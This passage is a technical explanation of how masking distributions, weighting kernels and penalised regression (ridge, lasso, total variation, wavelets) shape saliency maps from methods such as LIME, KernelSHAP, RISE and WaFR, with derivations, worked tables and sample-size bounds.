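| Rule, d = 100 | Masks with 40–60 visible | Masks with at most 10 or at least 90 visible | Standard deviation of K | Correlation |
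|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 96% | practically none | 5 | 0 |
| Uniform rate or size | 21% | 22% | 29 | 0.33 |
| KernelSHAP | 8% | 59% | 39 | 0.61 |

For d regions, KernelSHAP gives any two a correlation of 1 − 2/H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(d − 1). This follows because each region is visible half the time and two given regions are in different states with probability 1/H. The correlation rises from −0.09 with four regions to 0.44 with 20 and 0.61 with 100. Dividing a picture more finely under KernelSHAP therefore raises the correlation between regions as well as making them smaller. With coin tosses or a Beta rate, the correlation stays the same.

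KernelSHAP's rule is also a limiting case of the Beta construction. As a and b approach zero, nearly all masks become completely blank or completely intact, and among the rest, the probability of size k becomes proportional to 1/(k(d − k)).

### Coarse grids and several scales

None of these rules uses the position of a region. This is a problem when the regions are single pixels, because hiding isolated pixels removes very little information. Petsiuk and colleagues also argue against masking pixels independently because slight changes in pixel values can change the score greatly, and because there are so many possible masks that the estimate needs more samples. A 224 × 224 image has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible pixel masks, compared with 2⁴⁹ for a 7 × 7 grid.

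Their method, RISE, draws a small mask and enlarges it:

1. Draw an h × w grid of zeros and ones, each cell being 1 with probability p.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the picture, using bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly.
3. Cut out an area the size of the picture, starting at a random offset of up to one cell in each direction.

The blending gives a RISE mask values between 0 and 1, so the method darkens pixels by varying amounts instead of only showing or hiding them. The random offset moves the cell borders from mask to mask, which keeps a fixed grid from appearing in the map.

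The correlation now depends on distance. It is easiest to calculate for a version with sharp-edged square cells of side C and an offset that is uniform over one cell. Two pixels in the same cell are always in the same state, and two pixels in different cells are independent. Their correlation is therefore the probability that they share a cell. For pixels s apart horizontally and t apart vertically, that is

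(1 − s/C)(1 − t/C) if both s and t are below C, and 0 otherwise.

With 32-pixel cells, two pixels in the same row have a correlation of 0.75 when they are 8 pixels apart and zero when they are 32 or more apart. Smooth blending extends this range. With bilinear interpolation in the same idealised setting, the correlation is 0.25 at a distance of one cell and reaches zero at two cells.

A 7 × 7 grid with p = 1/2 groups pixels by position, but it hides about half the picture nearly every time, with a standard deviation of roughly 7 percentage points, just as coin tosses for 49 regions would. Drawing the masking rate from a uniform distribution makes the hidden share vary greatly, but without regard to position. The term "correlated masks" can refer to either method.

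Danese and colleagues adapt the RISE method to a regression on patches. They draw a 7 × 7 grid of fair coin tosses, enlarge and shift it, and average the result over each of 256 patches. A patch is visible if its average is above 0.5. The mask values are then zeros and ones again, so a linear surrogate can use them directly. Neighbouring patches still tend to appear together.

Coarse grids can also waste queries. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, notes that independent cells sometimes all come out hidden or all visible, and that such masks do not help locate anything. On a grid with n cells, each visible with probability p, the whole picture is hidden with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is negligible for 7 × 7 cells and p = 1/2, but for 4 × 4 cells and p = 1/16 it is 36 per cent, and all of those queries return the score of the same blank picture.

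The mask generator in Sakowicz's variant of RISE guarantees that every mask hides the image only partially, which changes the masking distribution. If the generator redraws blank masks, the visibility rate in the 4 × 4 example rises from 0.06 to about 0.10, and later formulas that need the rate should use the higher value. The variant also replaces the square cells with those of a Voronoi mesh, in which each cell contains the points closest to one of several scattered centres. This change is meant to let large hidden areas follow the outlines of objects more closely than squares can.

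RISE uses one grid size throughout. A multi-scale distribution, which extends the recipe by one step, also draws the grid size:

1. Draw a grid size, for example 4, 7, 14 or 28 cells per side with equal probability.
2. Draw the cells of that grid, enlarge it and shift it as in RISE.

The visibility rate stays at p, because every grid size has the same rate. The correlation between two pixels is the average of their correlations under the separate grid sizes. For a picture 224 pixels wide with sharp-edged cells:

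| Distance in the same row | 7 × 7 only | 28 × 28 only | Random choice of four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 16 pixels | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 40 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The multi-scale masks have some correlation at every distance up to 56 pixels, the width of the largest cell. Some masks hide a whole head, while others hide an ear and leave the eye beside it visible. The hidden share of the image also varies more on coarser grids, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points on the 4 × 4 grid and 2 on the 28 × 28 grid.

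A user can combine this with a random rate. If two pixels share a cell with probability s, and the rate comes from a Beta(a, b) distribution, their correlation is s + (1 − s)/(a + b + 1). With a uniform rate, two pixels that share a cell half the time have a correlation of 0.67, and pixels too far apart to share a cell have a correlation of 0.33.

### Hierarchical search

The word "hierarchical" is also used for methods that work quite differently. A hierarchical masking distribution is fixed in advance, so the user can generate all the masks before querying the classifier, whereas in a hierarchical search the scores from earlier masks determine the later ones.

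Danese and colleagues describe two hierarchical methods. HiPe refines regions according to the credit they have received so far. h-Shap divides a region into four quadrants, computes a Shapley value for each and repeats the process inside selected quadrants. Each division takes 16 queries, one for each way to show or hide the four quadrants.

Their own method for large images, WaFR, also starts with a search. It hides each square of a 4 × 4 grid in turn and records how much the score changes. If a square's change exceeds a set fraction of the largest change, WaFR splits that square into four and repeats the process on the smaller squares. The search needs 17 queries for the intact image and the initial grid, plus at most 4k for each level of splitting if it splits at most k squares per level. For an image of 8,192 pixels per side and a smallest square of 16 pixels per side, there are seven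 levels of splitting. With three splits per level, the search takes at most 101 queries, whereas hiding every 16-pixel square in turn would take 262,145, including one for the intact image.

The search saves work by assuming that a large square contains nothing important if hiding it barely changes the score. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when evidence is redundant, as it would if the two zebras stood in different squares. After the search, WaFR draws 127 random masks on a 16 × 16 grid to rank the areas it did not refine.

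The formulas for visibility rate and correlation do not apply to a search, because the probability of hiding a region depends on the classifier. A search would produce different masks for two classifiers given the same image.

### A weighting kernel as a change of distribution

In its regression, LIME multiplies the squared error on each mask z by a weighting kernel π(z), which is larger for masks that hide less of the image. Tan and colleagues show that this is equivalent to drawing the masks from another distribution and weighting them equally.

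Let P(z) be the probability of drawing mask z, and let Z be the average of the weight π(z) over all draws. Define a new distribution in which mask z has probability π(z)P(z)/Z. The average weighted error under the old distribution is then Z times the average unweighted error under the new one. Since Z is a positive constant, both regressions have the same solution.

The zebra photograph gives a small example. Suppose the user tosses fair coins and multiplies a mask's weight by 1/3 for every hidden zebra.

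| Visible | Probability when drawn | Weight | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1/4 | 1 | 9/16 |
| A only | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| B only | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| neither | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/16 |

The last column exactly matches independent draws with a visibility rate of 3/4. More generally, if each hidden region multiplies the weight by c, weighting fair coin flips is equivalent to drawing regions independently with a visibility rate of 1/(1 + c). Someone who reports a rate of 1/2 with this kind of kernel is therefore in effect studying mostly visible pictures.

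LIME's default fit includes a penalty of strength λ that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Tan and colleagues note that moving the weights into the distribution changes that strength to λ/Z, where Z is the average weight. A small average weight therefore has the same effect as a large penalty.

The equivalence holds in the limit of infinitely many masks. With only 1,000, reweighting can't make up for masks that were never drawn. KernelSHAP with 100 regions puts 59 per cent of its total weight on masks with at most 10 or at least 90 visible regions, and tossing a fair coin for each region almost never produces such a mask. A surrogate fitted to coin-toss masks with KernelSHAP's weights would therefore miss many of the masks that should count most, even though the weights are correct. Drawing the number k of visible regions out of d with probability proportional to 1/(k(d − k)) avoids this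 problem. Tan and colleagues similarly build LIME's weights into the sampling. They call the resulting sampler GLIME-Binomial and report that it needs far fewer masks for a stable explanation.

### The two written forms of LIME's kernel

Papers give different definitions of LIME's kernel. The two common versions both use an exponential function with a default width of 0.25, but they measure the distance between a mask and the intact picture differently.

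Garreau and Mardaoui use the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the mask and a list of ones. If v is the visible share of the regions, the distance is 1 − √v, and the weight is

exp(−(1 − √v)² / (2 × 0.25²)) = exp(−8(1 − √v)²).

Only the *share* matters, so hiding half of 20 regions and half of 200 gives the same weight.

Tan and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance, which for a mask of zeros and ones is just the number of hidden regions, h. The weight is

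exp(−h / 0.25²) = exp(−16h).

Elsewhere in the paper, they print the count itself as squared. The plain count must be the intended version, because their numerical examples match it and because only the plain count turns coin tosses into independent draws. For 20 regions, the two forms give:

| Hidden regions | Cosine form | Euclidean form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 0.87 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
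| 10 | 0.50 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 15 | 0.14 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ |

Under the Euclidean form, the intact picture outweighs all the others combined, so the regression has essentially one data point. The equivalent sampler would show each region with probability 0.9999999 and hide any region in only about one mask in 440,000. The average weight Z is about one millionth, so the penalty is effectively a million times stronger. Tan and colleagues conclude that the penalty dominates and pushes LIME's coefficients towards zero, which is correct for this kernel.

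LIME's released image code uses cosine distance by default. Its kernel is the square root of exp(−D²/width²), where D is the distance, which matches Garreau and Mardaoui's formula. A half-hidden picture therefore has a weight of about 0.5 rather than 10⁻⁷⁰, and the penalty's effective strength only doubles.

The default kernel barely changes the distribution of masks. With 100 regions, most masks show between 40 and 60, and their weights range only from 0.34 to 0.67. The equivalent distribution shows 50.8 regions on average instead of 50. By a standard measure, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, 1,000 weighted masks are worth roughly 970 equally weighted ones. The L in LIME stands for "local", but at the default settings for images, the surrogate describes the classifier on half-hidden pictures, almost as if there were no kernel.

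In *ULIME*, a thesis on LIME for images, Ansari found a compatible result by experiment. Weights from an unnormalised distance produced poor explanations, while weights from LIME's default normalised distance did about as well as equal weights for all masks. Ansari proposes dropping the weights altogether, and the arithmetic above suggests why this does little harm.

Vanishing weights therefore cannot explain instability under LIME's default image settings, although they can in software that uses the Euclidean form with a small width. The same problem occurs in the released code if a user switches the distance to Euclidean and leaves the width at 0.25. Because of the square root in that code, the weight is then exp(−8h), or about 10⁻³⁵ when 10 of a picture's 20 regions are hidden.

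Other packages use different defaults. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*, a wrapper around LIME, sets the width to 25 instead of 0.25. With the cosine distance, even a completely hidden picture then has a weight of 0.999, so the kernel gives all masks nearly equal weight. Xplique, another explanation library, uses a Euclidean distance and a width of 45. A width has no meaning without the distance it applies to, so reproducing a LIME explanation requires both, along with the exact formula and the rule for drawing the masks.

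## Fitting a sparse surrogate to the classifier's outputs

After the classifier scores every masked image, the user regresses the scores on the masks. The choice of fitting rule affects which regions get nonzero coefficients.

### Least squares, ridge and the lasso

Three common rules start from half the mean squared gap between the n recorded scores and the surrogate's predictions:

(1/2n) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − b₁zᵢ₁ − … − b_d zᵢ_d)²

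Least squares minimises this quantity alone. Ridge regression adds a penalty of r/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients, and the lasso adds λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Neither penalty includes the constant b₀.

LIME uses ridge regression for images by default. As Garreau and Mardaoui describe it, the software minimises the weighted sum of squared errors plus 1 times the sum of squared coefficients. With 1,000 masks, this corresponds to r = 0.001, or about 0.002 after accounting for LIME's weights, and the penalty lowers each coefficient by less than 1 per cent. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore drop the penalty from their analysis. Ridge also never sets a coefficient exactly to zero, so a default LIME explanation of an image looks sparse only because the software displays five regions.

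The lasso does produce zeros. For independent masks with visibility rate p, a short derivation shows when. Let v = p(1 − p), the variance of one region's visibility, and let cⱼ be the covariance between the score and the visibility of region j. With unlimited masks and the best constant b₀, the quantity to minimise is a fixed number plus one separate term per region:

½v bⱼ² − cⱼbⱼ + penalty on bⱼ

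- Without a penalty, the minimum is at bⱼ = cⱼ/v.
- With ridge, it is at cⱼ/(v + r), so every coefficient shrinks by the same proportion.
- With the lasso, the slope for positive bⱼ is v bⱼ − cⱼ + λ, which reaches zero at bⱼ = (cⱼ − λ)/v. That value is positive only if cⱼ is greater than λ. Negative coefficients mirror this. If cⱼ lies between −λ and λ, any move away from zero raises the total, so the coefficient stays at zero.

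The lasso moves each unpenalised coefficient towards zero by λ/(p(1 − p)), so a region keeps a nonzero coefficient only if the absolute value of its covariance with the score exceeds λ.

The amount by which the lasso shrinks the coefficients depends strongly on p. For the photograph of the dog, the score was 0.1 + 0.5 × head + 0.2 × body + 0 × grass − 0.1 × ball. With λ = 0.02, the lasso shrinks each coefficient toward zero by up to 0.08 at p = 0.5, where v is 0.25, and by up to 0.22 at p = 0.9, where v is 0.09.

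| Region | Unpenalised credit | Covariance, p = 0.5 | Lasso credit, p = 0.5 | Covariance, p = 0.9 | Lasso credit, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.42 | 0.045 | 0.28 |
| Body | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball | −0.1 | −0.025 | −0.02 | −0.009 | 0 |

The body and the ball drop out of the surrogate at p = 0.9, although the classifier, the photograph and the penalty are the same. This score is additive, so the unpenalised credits do not depend on p, and the penalty causes the whole difference. A region that is nearly always visible has a small covariance with the score even when its effect is large, because its visibility varies little. Lowering λ to 0.0072 at p = 0.9 would give the same credits as in the p = 0.5 column.

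Many statistical packages first rescale each column of the table to a standard deviation of 1. The reduction is then λ/√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.04 at p = 0.5 and 0.07 at p = 0.9, so rescaling weakens the dependence on p but doesn't remove it. Refitting by least squares to the regions with nonzero coefficients undoes the shrinkage but doesn't bring back the regions that were dropped. At p = 0.9, the head's coefficient returns to 0.5 and the body's stays at zero.

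The number of masks also limits how small λ can be. In a finite sample, a region with no effect still has a small nonzero covariance, typically about s√(p(1 − p)/n), where s is the standard deviation of whatever the surrogate fails to explain. Among 256 such regions, the largest will be roughly three times that. With s = 0.1, p = 0.5 and 1,023 masks, λ has to be about 0.005 to exclude these regions, and the lasso then also sets true effects smaller than 0.02 to zero. With 127 masks, it does so for effects up to about 0.06.

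### Regions that appear together

When masks are correlated, the terms for different regions no longer separate. A region's coefficient then stays at zero if the region's covariance with the *residual*, the part of the score that the other regions don't explain, is at most λ.

Suppose two neighbouring patches have correlation ρ and both support the class. Their covariances exceed λ by e₁ and e₂, with e₁ the larger. A fit with only the first patch gives it a coefficient of e₁/v. That coefficient already accounts for ρe₁ of the second patch's covariance, so the second patch enters only if e₂ is greater than ρe₁. With independent masks, ρ is 0 and this reduces to the earlier rule. With a correlation of 0.95, the second patch drops out if its excess is at least 5 per cent smaller than the first's.

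To see how the fitting rules differ, let p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.95, and suppose one sample of masks gives covariances of 0.105 and 0.100.

| Fitting rule | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Ridge, r = 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Ridge, r = 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.02 | 0.34 | 0 |

If a new sample reverses the two covariances, the two patches swap credits. Such reversals happen easily because two patches with this correlation are in different states in only 2.5 per cent of masks. A sample of 127 masks contains about three in which they differ, and a sample of 1,023 contains about 26. Least squares is as unstable as the lasso here. A ridge penalty evens out the credits only if it is much stronger than LIME's.

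In the extreme case where two patches always appear together, the scores determine only the sum of their coefficients. Lasso penalizes absolute values, so its penalty is the same for every split of that sum into two positive parts, whereas the ridge penalty is smallest when the parts are equal.

The statistical literature reports the same behaviour for many kinds of data. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes the lasso's choice among highly correlated inputs as "fairly arbitrary" and notes that it changes with small changes in the data. *Random lasso* (2011) says that the lasso is likely to select different subsets of the correlated variables from independent data sets with the same distribution. Redrawing the masks for one picture creates such data sets. If a lasso map credits a dog's left eye and not the patch beside it, the difference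 may therefore be due more to the masks drawn than to the classifier.

One remedy is the elastic net, which adds the ridge and lasso penalties together. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on penalised regression software, says that the elastic net keeps or drops correlated variables together and can still produce zeros. *Random lasso* notes that the ridge penalty forces correlated variables towards similar coefficients, even when their true effects have opposite signs. This can matter in images, where an ear may raise the score for "dog" while a cat's tail next to it lowers the score. Masks that more often hide one patch without the other directly reduce the correlation that causes the problem.

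### Logits or probabilities

The penalty λ has the same units as the score. Logits often range over ten units or more, while probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a λ chosen for one scale will not suit the other. Many programs therefore express λ as a fraction of the smallest value that sets every coefficient to zero. For independent masks, that value is the largest absolute covariance between a mask entry and the score.

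Even then, a surrogate fitted to the logit can keep different regions from one fitted to the probability. Suppose a two-class classifier has the logit −3 + 4 × head + 2 × body, and its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)).

| Visible | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | 0.05 |
| body | −1 | 0.27 |
| head | 1 | 0.73 |
| both | 3 | 0.95 |

With fair coins, the unpenalised credits for the head and body are 4 and 2 on the logit scale, and 0.68 and 0.22 on the probability scale. The body therefore has half the head's credit on the logit scale and about a third on the probability scale. If λ is 40 per cent of the smallest value that sets every credit to zero, the lasso keeps the body when fitted to logits but drops it when fitted to probabilities.

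If the classifier gives nearly all half-hidden images a probability close to zero for the class, a regression on probabilities depends on the few masks that leave the class recognisable. A regression on logits uses all the masks, but it also fits differences between very improbable outcomes that would never affect a decision. Logits are better for questions about the evidence for a class, and probabilities for questions about the prediction.

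### Where to impose the sparsity

The lasso described so far assumes that few *regions* matter. That is reasonable for 50 superpixels, but an object may cover 60 small patches out of 256, and the credits are then not sparse. They may still form flat areas with few borders. Penalising total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring credits, favours such maps.

Haar wavelets are another way to describe the map. In a row of eight patches, the first Haar coefficient measures the overall level, the second compares the left half with the right half, the next two compare the quarters within each half, and the last four compare adjacent patches. A penalty on these coefficients favours maps that need few of them.

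| Credits in a row of eight patches | Non-zero credits | Non-zero differences | Non-zero Haar coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.3 in all eight | 8 | 0 | 1 |

An isolated patch takes the fewest coefficients to describe when each region has its own coefficient. Total variation penalizes a block equally wherever it lies. Wavelets describe a block with few coefficients only if its edges line up with the halves and quarters into which they divide the image, and shifting the block by one patch doubles the number of coefficients. Each penalty favors maps of a certain shape, so a map with smooth, compact areas is weak evidence that the classifier uses such areas.

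### The linearly estimated gradient with total variation

In *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, Luo, Barut and Jin (2021) apply total variation to a method that uses noise instead of masks. Each query adds a random positive or negative amount to every part of the picture. No part of the picture is removed, so the method needs no fill, but the user has to choose the size and correlation of the noise.

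Their estimand is the *linearly estimated gradient*. It is the list of coefficients g that best predicts the change in score from the noise z, in the sense of the smallest mean squared error:

g = the minimiser of the mean of [f(x + z) − f(x) − g₁z₁ − … − g_d z_d]²

Here x is the intact picture. The formula has no constant term, so the surrogate passes exactly through the intact picture's score. If the noise z has covariance matrix C, and h is the mean of (change in score) × z, the solution g satisfies Cg = h. With very small noise, g approaches the ordinary gradient.

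Replacing h with its average over n queries gives an estimate, but one whose error falls slowly, in proportion to √(d/n). Luo and colleagues therefore solve this linear program:

minimise ‖Dg‖₁ subject to ‖(D⁺)ᵀ(h − Cg)‖∞ ≤ L

The matrix D has one row for each pair of adjacent patches, which computes the difference between their credits, so ‖Dg‖₁ is the total variation of the map. D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D, a substitute for the inverse that D lacks. The constraint keeps every entry of the transformed mismatch between h and Cg from exceeding L. Among the maps that satisfy it, all of which are compatible with the recorded scores up to the tolerance L, the program selects the one with the least total variation. Increasing L makes the map flatter and less detailed.

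For a 28 × 28 grid, their computer solved the program in under three seconds. They found the theoretical value of L too conservative, so they used 10 or 30 per cent of the smallest L that makes the map zero. They fitted each colour channel separately and summed the absolute values, so their final map does not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. In their examples, the pixels with the highest credit often formed scattered areas despite the penalty.

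Their main theorem bounds the error of the map, apart from a constant shift that total variation cannot detect. Let s be the number of non-zero differences between adjacent patches in the true map. With probability 1 − ε, the bound is proportional to

(1/κ) × √(s log(d/ε)/n)

where κ measures how well the noise distinguishes between maps with few borders. The remaining factor grows with the fourth root of d. Luo and colleagues conclude that, apart from logarithms, the number of queries has to grow as s√d. On their 28 × 28 grid √d is 28, and a square object of 10 × 10 patches has 40 non-zero differences, which gives 1,120 times a constant that depends on the noise. The theorem describes how the cost grows better than it predicts a budget, and their experiments used 6,000 queries.

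Independent noise is the best choice for the unpenalised estimate, but not for this one. To make κ large, Luo and colleagues set the covariance to

C = σ² × (DᵀD + a matrix with every entry equal to 1/d)

Each diagonal entry of DᵀD is a patch's number of neighbours, and the entry for two adjacent patches is −1. A patch away from the image border therefore has a correlation of about −0.25 with each of its four neighbours. The noise tends to push adjacent patches in opposite directions, creating sharp contrasts that help locate the borders of an object. In coarse masks like those RISE uses, neighbours tend to appear together instead.

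Luo and colleagues remark that the true coefficients also depend on C, so adjusting the noise changes the estimand as well as the convergence rate. They write that "certain estimands require fewer samples." Independent and correlated noise therefore estimate different coefficients, except when the score is linear over the range that the noise covers. The size of the noise also affects the estimand. They chose σ of about 0.02 because weaker noise barely changed the predictions and much stronger noise made the pictures unrecognisable.

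### WaFR's regression on patches and wavelets

WaFR, the method of Danese and colleagues, draws 1,023 masks over a 16 × 16 grid when the picture is no larger than the classifier's usual input. It fills each hidden patch with that patch's mean colour and records the logit of the class. It also queries the classifier once with the unmasked picture, but does not use the result in the fit.

The surrogate is linear in the 256 patches, with s standing for the list of their credits. WaFR writes that list as a sum of two parts:

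s = 2γ + Ψᵀβ

The vector γ has one entry per patch. The vector β has 256 Haar coefficients, one for the overall level and 255 for horizontal, vertical and diagonal contrasts within squares of 2, 4, 8 and 16 patches per side. The matrix Ψᵀ converts these coefficients into patch values. A lasso fits γ and β together, with the penalty λ × (Σ|γⱼ| + Σ|βⱼ|). The surrogate can use γ to represent small spots and β to represent broad areas.

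The factor of two halves the penalty for crediting a single patch, because a credit of 1 requires a γ of only 0.5. The table shows the penalty, in multiples of λ, for giving a credit of 1 to every patch in a square that lines up with the wavelets.

| Square | Through patches, without the factor | Through patches, with the factor | Through wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
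| 4 × 4 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 128 | 16 |

Without the factor, wavelets would already describe a 4 × 4 square with a lower penalty, rather than doing so only for larger areas. Many combinations of γ and β can produce the same credits, so only their sum is meaningful, and β alone does not show the scale at which the classifier works.

WaFR chooses λ separately for each picture by five-fold cross-validation. It splits the masks into five groups, fits the surrogate to four of them and measures how well it predicts the scores in the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. It repeats this for 30 values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from the value that sets every coefficient to zero down to a thousandth of it, and keeps the value that gives the best predictions. This does not guarantee that the surrogate selects the right patches, because when masks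 are correlated it can predict well while giving weight to a patch next to the right one.

To rank the patches that share a credit of zero, WaFR uses the second term mentioned earlier, a dense correction d made of differences between mean probabilities. It smooths d over about half a patch and combines the two maps:

a = s/max|s| + 0.15 × d/max|d|

Besides breaking ties, the correction can reverse the order of two patches whose sparse credits differ by less than 30 per cent of the largest sparse credit, because it can differ by up to 0.30 between them. Like any difference between means under correlated masks, it also gives some credit to a patch that has no effect but is next to an important one. Because the sum mixes scaled logits with scaled probabilities, the final values no longer measure how much the score changes, but like RISE's values, they are suitable for ranking patches.

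In larger pictures, a patch on the 16 × 16 grid may hide a small detail, so WaFR first runs the quadtree search described earlier. The threshold for splitting a square is a quarter of the largest logit change, in either direction, at that level. The square with the largest change always passes unless every change is zero, so the search continues down to squares of 8 pixels or less, or until it runs out of queries, even in a picture where no small area matters much. WaFR allows 2,048 queries in total and reserves 127 of them for random masks.

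Each square Q that contains a pixel adds to that pixel's search credit:

(drop in the logit when Q is hidden)/(area of Q)², halved for each level between Q and the smallest square searched there

Squares whose removal raises the logit add nothing. The squared area gives much more weight to small squares. If hiding a square lowers the logit as much as hiding the larger square around it, the larger one contributes only 1/32 as much.

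The final map ranks pixels first if they lie in small squares with positive search credit. It orders the rest by the regression on the 127 masks, which in this case also uses logits for the dense correction. WaFR then gives these remaining pixels negative values, whatever the sign of their regression coefficient, which Danese and colleagues call a design decision. A negative value on a large picture therefore does not mean that a region lowers the score. In 1 to 2 per cent of their runs on photographs of industrial defects and on crops of tissue slides, the regression set every coefficient to zero, so only the dense correction ranked the remaining pixels.

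### How many masks

The theoretical results below cover different fitting rules and kinds of error. Each gives a number of queries sufficient under its assumptions, omitting constants and, in some rows, logarithms. In the lasso row, k is the number of non-zero coefficients.

| Result | Fitting rule and perturbation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Garreau and Mardaoui | least squares with LIME's weights, fair coins | d⁷ × e^(4/ν²)/ε² |
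| Tan and colleagues | ridge, weights built into the sampler | d⁵ × e^(4/σ²)/ε² |
| Liu and colleagues | least squares, fair coins | d log(d/δ) + d/(δε) |
| Wainwright | lasso, independent Gaussian entries | 2k log(d − k) |
| Luo and colleagues | total variation, correlated noise | s√d |

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for a score between 0 and 1, LIME's coefficients lie within ε of their limit with probability at least 1 − η if the number of masks is at least the larger of 2¹⁵d⁴e^(2/ν²) and 2²¹d⁷e^(4/ν²)/ε², multiplied by log(8d/η). With 100 superpixels, LIME's default kernel width ν = 0.25, an error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this comes to about 10⁵¹ masks. Only about 10³⁰ different masks exist, so the theorem is no guide to how many masks to use. Much of the excess arises because the proof allows for every mask having the smallest possible weight, that of a completely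 hidden picture, which fair coin flips almost never produce.

Tan and colleagues compare their row with a bound for ordinary LIME that has an additional factor of 2^(8d), and conclude that LIME needs exponentially more masks. But both bounds only give a sufficient number of masks, so comparing them cannot show that LIME needs that many. Their experiment is better evidence. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they repeated each explanation with ten random seeds and compared the 20 regions with the highest credit. With the default width, LIME's overlap was still about 0.4 after more than 2,000 masks, so two runs shared roughly 11 of their 20 regions. The version that samples from the weighted distribution was stable after 200 to 400 masks. Their LIME used the Euclidean weights, so the gap does not apply to LIME's released image code.

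*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) gives a far more useful bound. It shows that, for fair-coin masks, a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than d is enough, and that no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. With that many queries, the squared error of the credits, divided by their squared size, is at most ε times the ratio of what the surrogate leaves unexplained to what it explains. A score that a linear formula describes well therefore needs fewer masks than one with many interactions.

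They also pair every mask with its complement, which shows the regions that the first one hides, so each region is visible in exactly half the sample. In tests on eight data sets with 8 to 241 features and 20 queries per feature, regression had a median relative squared error of at most 0.0012. An estimator that uses only differences between mean scores had median errors of 0.037 to 0.055 with the same number of queries. Both estimate the same values, but regression removes the noise that the other features cause. Twenty queries per region would mean 2,000 masks for 100 superpixels and 5,120 for WaFR's grid. The tests used tabular data, though, and image classifiers may well be less additive.

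The lasso can work with fewer masks than regions if few regions matter. Wainwright proved in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* that its success in finding the non-zero coefficients changes abruptly at a certain number of observations. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) gives that number as 2k log(d − k) for independent Gaussian entries, and proves that the threshold also holds when most entries are zero. With d = 256 patches, of which k = 20 matter, the threshold is about 220 masks. By the same formula, 127 masks would be enough if about 11 patches mattered, and 1,023 if about 100 did. These figures are optimistic for pictures, because the theory assumes a score that is exactly linear apart from noise, and the masks in WaFR are correlated.

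WaFR's own tests suggest that an informative penalty can save many queries. Danese and colleagues used a measure called insertion, which restores pixels in order of credit and averages the class probability along the way. On 500 photographs, WaFR needed 51 masks on one network and 46 on another to match a version without wavelets that used 127. When the researchers scrambled the positions of the patches inside the wavelets, it needed 62 and 64. Most of the saving therefore does not come from knowing which patches are neighbours. It may come from the single coefficient for the overall level, which scrambling leaves intact. With it, the lasso can raise or lower all 256 credits while being penalised for only one coefficient.

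## How the masking distribution changes which regions get credit

With unlimited masks and no penalty, each region's credit is a fixed number, and one can calculate how it depends on the masking distribution. The calculation is short for independent masks and slightly longer for hierarchical ones.

### A difference between two means

If each region is visible with probability p, independently of the others, then the least-squares coefficient for region j is the covariance between its visibility and the score, divided by p(1 − p). This equals m₁ − m₀, where m₁ is the mean score over the masks that show region j and m₀ is the mean over those that hide it.

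- The mean score over all masks is p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀.
- The mean of score × zⱼ is p m₁, because zⱼ is 1 in a share p of the masks and 0 in the rest.
- The covariance is therefore p m₁ − p[p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).
- Dividing by p(1 − p) leaves **m₁ − m₀**.

Because the draws are independent, the other regions are visible equally often whether region j is visible or hidden. So the difference m₁ − m₀ is also the average change in the score when region j goes from hidden to visible and the other regions stay the same. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) prove this in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, using the language of game theory, where the regions are players and the score is what a group of players earns. Their version also lets each player have a different probability of taking part.

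The limit that Garreau and Mardaoui derived for LIME looks more complicated because it includes LIME's weights:

credit of j = (1/c) × [σ₁ E(πf) + σ₂ E(πzⱼf) + σ₃ Σₖ E(πzₖf)]

Here π is the weight of a mask, E is the mean over fair-coin masks, and the sum covers all regions k other than j. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of regions and the kernel width. As the mask weights become equal, the constants tend to 1/4, −1/2, 1 and 0, and the formula becomes 4 × [½m₁ − ½E(f)] = 2(m₁ − E(f)). With fair coins, E(f) lies midway between m₁ and m₀, so this again equals m₁ − m₀. At other visibility rates, the factor 2 becomes 1/(1 − p).

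When the kernel makes regions correlated in the weighted sample, the third term removes the part of the score that the other regions account for.

The formula is also linear in f, so if a score is the sum of two simpler scores, each region's credit is the sum of its credits under those two scores. This holds for any masking distribution as long as the fit has no penalty.

### Regions that need or replace each other

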